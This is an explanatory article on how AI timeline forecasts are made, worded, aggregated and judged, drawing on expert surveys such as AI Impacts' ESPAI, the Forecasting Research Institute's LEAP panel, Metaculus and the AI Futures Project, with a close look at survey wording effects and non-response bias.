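# How forecasts of AI timelines and capabilities are made, published, judged and used

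## What AI forecasts are and who makes them

An AI forecast is a dated or probabilistic statement about what AI systems will be able to do and when. Some forecasts are narrow and short-range, such as how long a programming task the best model will be able to complete by the end of the year. The forecasts that attract the most attention concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Almost every forecaster defines AGI differently. A forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability is usually called a timeline. Timelines come from surveys of researchers, expert panels, forecasting websites, extrapolations from past measurements, quantitative models and the remarks of company leaders. Funders, governments and AI companies have to consider them when planning.

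Expert forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive shifted over five years from the middle of the century towards the near term, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organisation RAND. The review found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved in the same direction. Language models drafted the text and human researchers checked it.

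### Reading a forecast

Nobody knows the year, so a proper timeline spreads probability over many years. Suppose someone asks an imaginary forecaster when AI will reach a certain level of capability, and gets these answers:

| By the end of | Probability that AI has reached the level |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% |
| 2028 | 10% |
| 2030 | 25% |
| 2034 | 50% |
| 2045 | 75% |
| 2070 | 90% |
| 2100 | 94% |

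Each row includes everything above it, so the figures can only rise. The median is the year beside 50%, here 2034, which the forecaster thinks is equally likely to be too early or too late. The 10th percentile is 2028, meaning a one in ten chance of arrival by then. The 90th percentile is 2070, which leaves a one in ten chance that arrival comes later or never. Subtracting one row from another gives the chance for the years between, so the chance of arrival from 2031 to 2034 is 25%. The 6% left over after 2100 is one reason to quote a median instead of an average, because there is no average date if "never" is a possible answer.

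The 10th percentile is six years before the median, while the 90th is thirty-six years after it. This skew is common in timeline forecasts because a milestone can't arrive in the past but can be delayed for decades. It also makes the median later than the most likely single year. In the table, 2029 and 2030 share 15%. If the probability in each range is split evenly among its years, these two get about 7.5% each, more than any later year, but the cumulative probability doesn't reach 50% until 2034. The same distinction came up with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the arrival of superhuman AI by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). Seven months after publishing it, they added a note to prevent misunderstandings, explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

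Real forecasts have the same shape. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) is a question on the forecasting website Metaculus. In late October 2025, users' median forecast was June 2033, with a 25% chance of a date before mid-October 2028 and a 25% chance of a date after June 2045. Because a median alone doesn't show this spread, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two points on the distribution. Its example is a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance that it will be by 2103.

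It is also easy to drop the conditions attached to a median. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI, as defined below, would exist before 2100. Assuming it would, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional chance reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065. This is rough, because the two medians come from separate answers and need not belong to the same person. The post's heading gives the date as 2050 without the condition.

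### The terms forecasters use

A milestone is a defined event whose date or probability people forecast. Its definition can combine several conditions. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI milestone requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Running the system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

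Resolving a question means deciding, under rules fixed in advance, what the true answer was. Metaculus compares these rules to a legal contract and lets only its administrators apply them. They can resolve a yes-or-no question as Yes, as No, as Ambiguous when the facts are too unclear, or as Annulled when an assumption behind the question has failed. Forecasters receive no score in the last two cases. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question instead depends on whether more than half of its panellists agree that AGI exists, so a forecaster has to predict both the technology and the opinions of fellow panellists.

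Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of a hundred events, about seventy of them occur. A single event shows very little about calibration, since events with a 30% chance happen fairly often. This makes timeline forecasts hard to judge, because the first arrival of AGI would be a single event. Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

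Aggregation means combining many people's forecasts into one. The most common method is to take the median, which is the middle answer when the forecasts are put in order. If five people say 2028, 2030, 2034, 2050 and 2090, the median is 2034 and the average is about 2046. Changing 2090 to 2500 would raise the average but not the median. Metaculus uses a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. It reports that the combined forecast often beats any individual's, because separate errors tend to cancel as long as the group does not lean the same way. AI forecasters may lean the same way. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, criticises Metaculus partly because its AI forecasters seem unusually interested in AI.

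A superforecaster is someone who was highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. It is unclear whether that skill carries over to forecasting a new technology decades ahead, and 80,000 Hours lists this as a weakness of the group. It also notes that the 33 superforecasters in a 2022 exercise gave AGI a 25% chance by 2048 before ChatGPT was released.

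### Who publishes what

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It asks researchers with papers at leading AI venues about dozens of milestones and publishes the combined probabilities and median years. Two of these milestones come up in most discussions of timelines, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL). HLMI is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. FAOL is reached when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

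The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since 2025. It surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. After every round, it reports each group's median answers.

Metaculus publishes a distribution for each question that shifts whenever users revise their forecasts, along with a record of how its past forecasts turned out. Users state probabilities directly rather than buying and selling shares in an outcome, as traders in a prediction market do. In its long-running AGI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, users forecast when someone will devise, test and publicly announce such a system, under a four-part definition that includes robotic skills. By late 2026 the estimate was 15 April 2030, about three years earlier than the October 2025 estimate.

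METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) mostly supplies measurements, which other people use to forecast dates. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On 8 May 2026 METR put the 80% time horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Epoch AI, a research organisation, also mainly produces data and trend analysis. It sometimes reviews other people's past predictions, as in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which it wrote with two other groups.

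One of those two was the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*. It publishes scenarios, a quantitative model with adjustable assumptions, and updates several times a year. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that timelines had shortened only slightly. Less than three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) shortened them sharply, mainly because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. The main milestone in these forecasts is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

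Company leaders forecast in speeches, interviews and blog posts, usually giving a year or a range of years but no rules for judging whether the forecast came true. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said at Davos that he expected systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. He did not specify how many people or tasks could be exceptions before the forecast would be wrong. Leaders see the next generation of models before anyone else, and they also have products to sell and money to raise.

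Individual writers publish essays, newsletters and podcasts, often giving one probability and a long argument for it. Some also check forecasts against results. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts by several groups, and by Todd, with 18 months of results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, disagreed mildly with the AI Futures Project about 2027 and listed the different things people mean by timelines, from the existence of a system to the moment when human decisions stop mattering. The podcaster Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, defended a forecast of superintelligence (AI that does nearly everything better than people) by 2030.

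Patel's interviews also record other people's numerical forecasts. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports a forecast by Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, that gives the probability of an event by a set date. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) features Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who expects slower progress.

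### Forecasts from 2026 side by side

| Forecaster, 2026 | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, April–May, Forecasting Research Institute | Most panellists agree that AGI exists (commercially available, beats 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work, cost capped) | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 (superforecasters: 2047) |
| LEAP experts, April–May, Forecasting Research Institute | AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | Median 2030 (superforecasters: 2028) |
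| Users of Metaculus, late in the year | Public announcement of a general AI system, robotic skills included | 15 April 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, November, Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November, Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
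| Mowshowitz, November | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Paul Christiano, November, interview with Patel | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, on the current trajectory |
| Ege Erdil, November, debate hosted by Patel | Full automation | Median 2040 |

The dates in the right-hand column span a quarter of a century, partly because some experts disagree but also because the forecasts are about different things. The superhuman AI researcher has to be good at one kind of work inside one company, while LEAP's AGI has to master every desk job in the economy, be on sale, stay under a cost cap and win a vote. The LEAP experts also answered in the spring, months before the METR estimate that led the AI Futures Project to change its forecast, and their 2050 date depends on the condition described above.

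Wording alone can produce gaps this large. Sarma and colleagues report that in the 2023 ESPAI, the median forecast was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, a difference of 69 years between two similar-sounding milestones. They also found plenty of disagreement that definitions cannot explain among people with similar training who look at the same data.

Comparing forecasts of the same event shows that kind of disagreement. Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project both estimated the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, one slightly above 50% and the other slightly below. Erdil told Patel there was about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo told Patel the chance was more than 50%. Erdil traced this real disagreement to one question, whether better software can keep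 speeding up AI research when the stock of computing power stays fixed. But they disagree much less than "2040 against 2027" suggests, and both thought the difference in probability was not huge.

### From question to use

A forecaster first chooses a milestone and writes the question, including the rules for resolving it. Panellists answering LEAP's question about eight-hour software tasks have little need to argue over what counts, because METR publishes the measurement. To get numbers, the forecaster can then survey researchers, convene a panel, open a question on a platform, extend a measured trend or build a model. Many forecasters use several of these methods and compare the results.

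The forecaster next publishes the forecast, ideally with the whole probability distribution, the date it was made and any conditions attached. When the evidence changes, the forecaster has to revise the forecast and say what changed. Once the outcome is known, someone resolves the question and scores the forecast. No such score exists yet for AGI, so anyone deciding how much to rely on a timeline has to look at the forecaster's record on nearer-term questions and at what the forecaster would gain if people believed the forecast.

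The last task is to act on the forecast, by funding one project ahead of another, preparing a government for an early arrival, or setting the point at which a company must add safeguards. Sarma and colleagues say forecasts commonly fail at this stage, because an official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular policy would raise or lower that chance. They recommend asking conditional questions about how the timeline would change under different courses of action. To write such questions, a forecaster must first learn what the decision is.

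## Choosing a milestone and wording the question

Nobody could resolve the question "When will AI reach human level?" because it doesn't specify which humans AI has to match, at what work, how reliably or at what cost. It also leaves open whether one laboratory demonstration would be enough, and who would decide. Two people who expect the same things to happen could therefore answer 2028 and 2060.

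To repair the question, its author has to choose a milestone, an answer format and a way to judge the outcome. Choices that look minor have moved published forecasts by decades.

### Choosing the milestone

The broadest milestones are HLMI, which covers every task, and FAOL, which covers every occupation. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked about both in the 2023 ESPAI, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore any advantage that comes from being human, as in jury service. These instructions remove arguments about how quickly businesses buy new technology and about jobs that people will always want a person to do. But failure at one obscure craft would be enough to delay either milestone, and nobody could test every task to confirm that it had been reached.

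LEAP's AGI definition is narrower. It excludes physical work, so slow progress in robotics can't delay the milestone. It measures AI against the professionals of 2025, so the standard doesn't rise as professionals use AI to improve their own work. It requires only 90% of tasks, so AI can fail at a few and still qualify. Its cost limit is looser than HLMI's, which requires AI to be cheaper than people. Its availability requirement is stricter, because a system that a company keeps for its own use doesn't count.

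The SAR milestone that Lifland and colleagues use depends on whether a company would rather have AI researchers or human ones. The advantage is that this single judgement covers dozens of research skills, weighted by how much each matters to the company. But no company will ever face that choice, since it can always have both. Outsiders would have to infer the answer from other evidence, such as how much faster research has become, and the company might not want to share that evidence.

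A benchmark score is much easier to check, but the question still needs careful wording. In 2025 LEAP panellists forecast the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that typically take experts hours or days. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules for cases in which the score became unavailable or misleading. The question excluded a harder tier of problems that Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, was adding. If Epoch changed the older problems, the Forecasting Research Institute would pay for a test on the version from April 2025. If Epoch stopped publishing scores, perhaps because AI had solved nearly everything, at least three experts from outside the panel would help to settle the answer. The institute could also adjust or throw out a score if an AI had trained on the problems.

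| Milestone | Work covered | Main difficulty in settling it |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task | Nobody can test every task |
| FAOL | Every occupation | People disagree about what doing a whole job involves |
| LEAP's AGI | Non-physical occupations, with a cost cap | The panel's opinion decides |
| SAR | AI research inside a company | The company never faces the choice |
| Benchmark score | The problems in one test | The test can change, leak or become too easy |

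The milestones that are easiest to check tend to be the least relevant to what people want to know. A FrontierMath score is precise, but it is little help to someone planning for mass unemployment. A mix of questions usually works better, with some directly relevant to the decision and others that will have clear answers within a year or two.

Some questions combine a public event with a judgement. LEAP panellists also forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous list of hard mathematics problems. The answer is No unless the Clay Mathematics Institute, which created the list, reports the solution, so even a proof that every mathematician accepted would not count until then. If people solved the problem with help from AI, a majority of five specialists must also agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably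 impossible to produce without AI.

### Tasks and occupations

The 2023 ESPAI's median forecasts were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, a 69-year gap that shows how much the choice of milestone can matter. The HLMI date combines the answers of 1,714 researchers, and the FAOL date those of 774. Forecasts have changed a lot since the survey, so both dates are outdated, but the gap is still a useful warning.

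The gap is odd because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. FAOL should therefore arrive at about the same time as HLMI or earlier. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had the same problem, with gaps of more than sixty years, so it wasn't a fluke of one sample. The gap was much smaller between the dates by which researchers collectively gave each milestone a 10% chance, which were 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL.

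Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they list several differences that might matter. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents reached the FAOL question after forecasting the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and naming an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon's whole job may make automation seem harder than thinking about "tasks" in the abstract. Some respondents may also have pictured physical work only when they read about occupations, or forecast when employers would actually replace people despite being told to forecast when machines could do the work.

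Quoting only one of these dates gives a very different impression from quoting only the other. AI Impacts looked at twenty articles citing the survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two results. Six of those reported only HLMI, and one reported both HLMI and FAOL.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

Even with the milestone fixed, the format of the answer matters. ESPAI's organisers split respondents at random. One half received fixed probabilities and had to supply the number of years. The other half received fixed numbers of years and had to supply the probabilities. These are the median answers for HLMI in 2023, before any statistical processing:

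| What respondents received | Median answer |
|---|---|
| 10% chance | 5 years |
| 50% chance | 20 years |
| 90% chance | 50 years |
| Within 10 years | 10% |
| Within 20 years | 30% |
| Within 40 years | 50% |

The two halves of the table should agree. If the median answer for a 50% chance is 20 years, then half the respondents think HLMI is at least 50% likely within 20 years. The median probability for 20 years should therefore be 50%, but it was 30%. Among respondents asked for probabilities, the median didn't reach 50% until 40 years out, twice as long.

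The wording of the question also affected forecasts for milestones other than HLMI. Of the researchers asked for the year by which retail sales jobs would have a 50% chance of being automated, about 85% named 2043 or earlier. Among those asked for the probability of automation by 2043, the median answer was 50%, so half of them put the chance at 50% or lower.

Respondents were assigned a format at random, so differences between the two groups of people are unlikely to explain the differing answers. Most respondents probably had no settled probability curve before they opened the survey and worked out an answer on the spot, influenced by the numbers in the question. AI Impacts raises the possibility that expert opinion on this subject is "undefined or unstable", in which case part of the apparent disagreement among experts comes from the wording. A larger sample would measure the two inconsistent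 answers more precisely without reconciling them.

The answers still carry some information. After processing, the 50% point was 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities format and 34 in the fixed-years format. Both are shorter than the 37 years from the 2022 survey, which combined the two formats, so researchers' expectations had moved earlier. A change between two surveys with the same wording is easier to trust than the date in either one. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. Anyone running a smaller survey can do the same, but should also publish the two results separately.

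### When a panel decides the answer

LEAP's organisers prefer to resolve questions with published data or commissioned research. Where neither is available, they ask panellists on the resolution date for their best estimate of the true value, and use the panel's estimate as the answer. The forum post *Long list of AI questions* similarly proposes a "resolution council", whose best estimate would resolve questions such as how much the world spends on training AI.

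This makes it possible to score forecasts of things that nobody measures, but the answer then depends on who is on the panel. LEAP's question about the general speed of AI progress, which will resolve in December 2030, listed the panel's make-up at the time: 40% computer scientists, 35% policy specialists, 15% people from industry and 10% economists. The institute promised to recruit a panel with the same mix if the membership changed significantly. Even with the same mix, the answers could still drift if experts become harder to impress, because a system they would have called astonishing in 2025 might seem ordinary in 2030.

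LEAP's AGI question also depends on the panel's opinion, but it asks whether a majority will agree, which is an event a forecaster can give a probability. The question about the speed of progress differed in this respect, and it caused a dispute in November 2025.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

The question described three scenarios for the end of 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours.
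- In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all such jobs of up to five days, and robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- In the rapid scenario, no freelance software engineer can outperform AI, and research that once took years takes days, weeks or months.

Panellists forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the best match for progress up to then. The average expert forecast 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. Murphy and colleagues first published these figures as probabilities, writing that the average expert saw a "23% chance" of a world closest to the rapid scenario.

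Yarrow Bouchard noticed that this wasn't what panellists had forecast, and titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, set out the problem in detail. The report had mixed up three questions:

- How likely is it that progress will be rapid?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"?

Panellists had been asked the question about percentages. A footnote described a question close to the one about the most common choice, and the main text presented the results as if they answered the question about progress itself.

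The answers can differ a lot. In titotal's example, a forecaster thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. The forecaster also thinks "rapid" has a 90% chance of being the panel's most common choice if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The overall chance that "rapid" is the most common choice is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

A percentage of panellists is even further from a probability. Suppose a panellist expected 85% of colleagues to choose "rapid" if progress was rapid and 15% otherwise. If the panellist gave the probability-weighted average of these as their forecast, an answer of 23% would mean they thought rapid progress only about 11% likely, because 0.11 × 85 + 0.89 × 15 is roughly 23. LEAP's scoring rule for such estimates penalises the square of the error, so the average is the right answer. But a panellist who gave the most likely result instead would have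 written 15%, and readers could not tell from that number how likely the panellist thought rapid progress was.

Probably few panellists did any of this arithmetic. The question was more than three pages long, and its introduction contained the instruction to "select which scenario, in sum, you feel best represents your views", which sounds like a request for their own opinion. One superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted misreading the question.

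The institute corrected the report in three places. The new text says the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute's researchers also defended the design, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so nobody could score a direct question about progress. Ezra Karger, a co-author, added that a panellist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully forecast what everyone else will say. Karger also argued that the mistake did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence.

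titotal accepted that the rest of the report could stand, since this was one question out of 18. But the correction couldn't repair the data. Some panellists probably gave the chance of rapid progress and others the expected share of votes, and there is no way to separate them now. The 23% is therefore weak evidence of how likely experts thought rapid progress was. The remedy titotal proposes is to ask directly for the probability of each scenario, even though nobody can score the answer, and then to add questions about the panel's vote that can be scored.

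Bouchard also objected, in a comment on titotal's post, that the slow scenario already contains a lot of progress. It includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, though slowly and with occasional help. Metaculus users' median date for a reliable household robot was mid-2032. Because panellists will choose the best match, a world with much less progress would still count as slow, so the 28% covers everything from near-stagnation to the progress the scenario describes.

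### A checklist for question writers

- Write down the decision that the forecast is for, and pick a milestone that could change it.
- Specify the work, the people AI has to match and the year whose standards apply.
- State whether it is enough that AI could do the work, or whether people must be using it.
- Set limits on cost, errors and human help.
- Decide whether systems that a company keeps private will count.
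- Name the data source or the judges, and a fallback in case the source disappears or the test changes.
- If a panel will decide, ask forecasters separately for their own view.
- Put any condition, such as "no deliberate slowdown", inside the question.
- Give some forecasters fixed dates and others fixed probabilities.
- Ask a few people to explain the draft in their own words. LEAP's organisers had to drop a question about AI in schools because forecasters had read it in opposite ways, even after extensive vetting.
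- Report the result in the same terms as the question.

### Rewriting a bad question

Suppose a foundation is considering funding a four-year training programme for AI safety researchers. The money would be largely wasted if AI could do a new researcher's job by the time the students finished, at the end of 2030. The foundation's staff start with the question "When will AI reach human level?"

Only one kind of work matters to this decision, so the staff change the question to "When will AI match a newly trained AI safety researcher?" Two forecasters could still disagree about what "match" means, so the staff decide on a trial in which AI systems and new researchers carry out the same projects, and reviewers compare the reports without knowing who wrote them. The question becomes "When will reviewers rate AI's reports as highly as those of new researchers?"

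An AI could still pass by doing well on one lucky project, by running up an enormous bill or by getting constant help from an expert. The staff therefore set a number of projects, a pass mark, a cost limit and a rule against human help. They only want to know about systems that they could use themselves, so they exclude private ones. They also need a plan in case the trial doesn't take place. Finally, they choose dates on either side of the end of the programme, and tell forecasters to include the possibility that governments or companies slow AI down, because a slowdown would make the training more valuable. The finished question reads:

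> What is the probability that an AI system on public sale will pass the foundation's research trial by 31 December 2028, by 31 December 2030 and by 31 December 2032? The foundation will hold the trial every December, with 50 projects that each take a newly trained AI safety researcher about a month. To pass, an AI must receive no human help after the initial instructions and cost no more per project than a month of the researcher's pay. Three reviewers, who don't know who wrote each report, must rate the AI's report at least as highly as the researcher's on 40 or more projects. If the foundation can't hold the trial, five outside researchers who have not made forecasts will vote on whether any system on sale would have passed. Forecasts should include the chance that governments or companies deliberately slow AI development.

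The staff would send this version to a random half of their forecasters. The other half would see the same rules but give the years by which they think a pass is 10%, 50% and 90% likely, with "never" as a possible answer.

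## Surveying AI researchers and combining their answers

AI researchers are an obvious choice to answer forecasting questions about AI, because they know what current systems do badly and which problems remain unsolved after years of work. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an early poll of this kind, conducted in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

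ESPAI has since become the main series. AI Impacts has kept the questions almost identical across surveys, so that changes in the answers mostly reflect changes in opinion.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues checked whether chance differences in who replied could explain the second change. Among respondents who received fixed probabilities, a difference that large would occur in about one in ten thousand surveys if opinion had not changed. Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was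 one year. Respondents already thought most of these tasks were less than ten years away, so the dates had less room to move. Still, researchers seem to have changed their minds more about AI in general than about specific tasks.

The newest results, in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024. The subtitle describes their views as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". At least one forecast doesn't fit "sooner". Todd reports that the median respondent expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054, compared with 2050 (27 years away) in the 2023 survey. The four-year difference could easily be noise, since only about 250 people forecast each task in 2023. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by AI, to one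 of these mathematics problems.

### From a list of authors to 2,778 replies

A survey of AI researchers needs a rule for who counts as one. If organisers pick experts by reputation, or post a link and let it spread, readers will wonder whether a different selection would have changed the results. AI Impacts instead selected people by publication, and its 2023 survey included everyone who had published in the previous year at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI or in the journal JMLR. The earlier surveys covered only NeurIPS and ICML. Authors from the four new venues held similar opinions to authors from the original two, so the wider population probably doesn't account for the thirteen-year drop.

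Anyone can check a rule like this, but it gives a student who co-wrote one paper the same weight as the head of a laboratory. It also excludes company researchers who don't publish, even those who have spent months working with a model that the public hasn't seen.

The organisers found contact details for about 20,000 authors. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, describes the invitations in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The organisers wrote to each author individually, with an announcement beforehand and many reminders afterwards. In 2022, invitations without reminders brought replies from 8% or 9% of people, about half the rate that the organisers usually reach after several reminders. They also paid $50 for each completed survey, about $100,000 in total. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", because a message about the dangers of AI might have attracted people who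 worry about them and put off everyone else.

Before the survey, the organisers tested the questions on people who thought aloud as they answered. This catches misreadings that would go unnoticed in the finished data, because a respondent who misunderstands a question can still give a plausible number.

The survey had far too many questions for one person, covering 39 tasks, four occupations, HLMI, FAOL, the causes of AI progress and several kinds of risk. The organisers wanted to take up only about 15 minutes of each respondent's time, so they gave each person a random selection of the questions, including four of the 39 tasks. They gave the questions they thought most important to more people, which is why HLMI has more than twice as many answers as FAOL. Because a computer assigned the questions at random, the people who answered each one still represent all the respondents, though less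 precisely.

Respondents had from 5 to 24 October 2023 to take part. The 2,778 who did were 15% of those the organisers had contacted.

### The people who didn't reply

On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, although some critics thought that respondents had skipped the questions they disliked. The figure was lowest, at 90%, for a question about how many years it would take to automate the job of AI researcher. Only about a quarter of respondents answered a question about the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or something similarly bad, within a hundred years, because the other three-quarters received one of two other versions of the question.

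Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the last page. AI Impacts calculated the most that the missing 5% could have raised the median answer to the extinction question. If they all left before that question and were the people least worried about AI, adding them back at the bottom of the list would move the median down to about the 47.5th percentile of the recorded answers. If another 5% skipped the question and were also the least worried, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile. The answer at both percentiles was 5%, the same as the published median.

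This calculation works only because so few people are missing. It is useless for the 85% who never started, because they outnumber the respondents by more than five to one. If they all disagreed with the respondents, the true median could be almost anything. This risk is called non-response bias, which occurs when the people who reply differ from the people who don't in ways that affect the answers.

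AI Impacts points out that a 15% response rate is normal for this sort of survey. An analysis of 199 surveys from 2003 found a median rate of 26%, but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was only about 10%. This is a fair defence of how the organisers ran the survey, but it does little to address the worry about bias, because a normal response rate can still produce an unrepresentative group.

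AI Impacts also compares its survey with one that O'Donovan and colleagues published in 2025. That survey had 53% more respondents but a response rate of 4%, which implies more than 100,000 invitations. AI Impacts says that O'Donovan and colleagues didn't make clear how they chose whom to invite, excluded about 20% of completed surveys and reported no attempt to measure non-response bias. AI Impacts is judging a rival survey, but it is right that the extra respondents don't help much. They reduce random error, which is already small in any survey of thousands of people, but don't reduce bias.

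The O'Donovan survey can't be used to check ESPAI's dates because it was mainly about attitudes. Tech Brew (2025) reported, for example, that 25% of respondents working in the AI industry wanted companies to be free to train AI on any public data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academic researchers sided with the public. The mix of industry and academic respondents can therefore affect a survey's results, which is a reason to publish the two groups' answers separately.

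### Did worried researchers take over the survey?

The most serious criticism of ESPAI is that people who fear AI were more willing to take part. AI Impacts agrees that AI safety researchers are probably over-represented. A few people wrote in to check that their safety-minded colleagues had been invited.

Too few people who work on AI safety seem to have responded to affect the results much. The organisers asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose the top answer, that it had been a particular interest, and most people who work on AI safety would presumably choose it. The organisers also looked separately at respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", meaning it had come up in a few conversations at most. These people are unlikely to have filled in the survey out of fear of AI, and their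 median probability of extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as everyone else's.

That is good evidence about the risk figures but weaker evidence about timelines. The invitation did not mention the questions about risk, but it did say the survey was about AI progress. That may have appealed more to researchers who expect AI to transform the world within ten years than to those who expect another slow decade. Sarma and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of expert surveys, which may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. If so, the forecast dates would be too early.

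The organisers found one bias in the opposite direction. They looked up the backgrounds of many people who hadn't replied, and found that researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia replied at only 84% of the average rate. In the same survey, these researchers expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did. Because they were underrepresented, the survey's dates are too late.

A rough calculation shows that the effect is small. If half of the 20,000 authors had studied in Asia and replied at 84% of the average rate, they would make up 42% of the respondents. Correcting this would add 8 percentage points to their weight, and 8% of 11 years is less than one year. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the population, so their low response rate can't have moved the results far either.

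The organisers could make this comparison only for information they could look up, which did not include people's opinions about HLMI. In 2024 they added a link for people who didn't want to take part to explain why. Of the tens of thousands of people invited, 12 used it. Two of them said they declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as distant risks drawing attention away from present ones.

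AI Impacts suggests that offering some people much more than $50 would be a better test. Higher pay should bring in researchers who would normally ignore the invitation. If their forecasts match everyone else's, the 85% who didn't respond probably wouldn't have changed the result. If their forecasts are later, the published dates are too early, and the size of the gap gives some idea of how much. A smaller survey could do this cheaply by choosing fifty non-respondents at random and paying them well.

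### Whether researchers can forecast

Even a perfect sample of AI researchers would consist of people who don't forecast for a living. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this and add that much of what determines the pace of AI lies outside researchers' expertise.

The answers support this doubt, because they differ too much for all the respondents to be good forecasters. When the 2023 organisers asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years, 15% of respondents gave 4% or lower and another 15% gave 75% or higher. Only 10% of a group of 671 thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, so many of them didn't know how unusual their views were.

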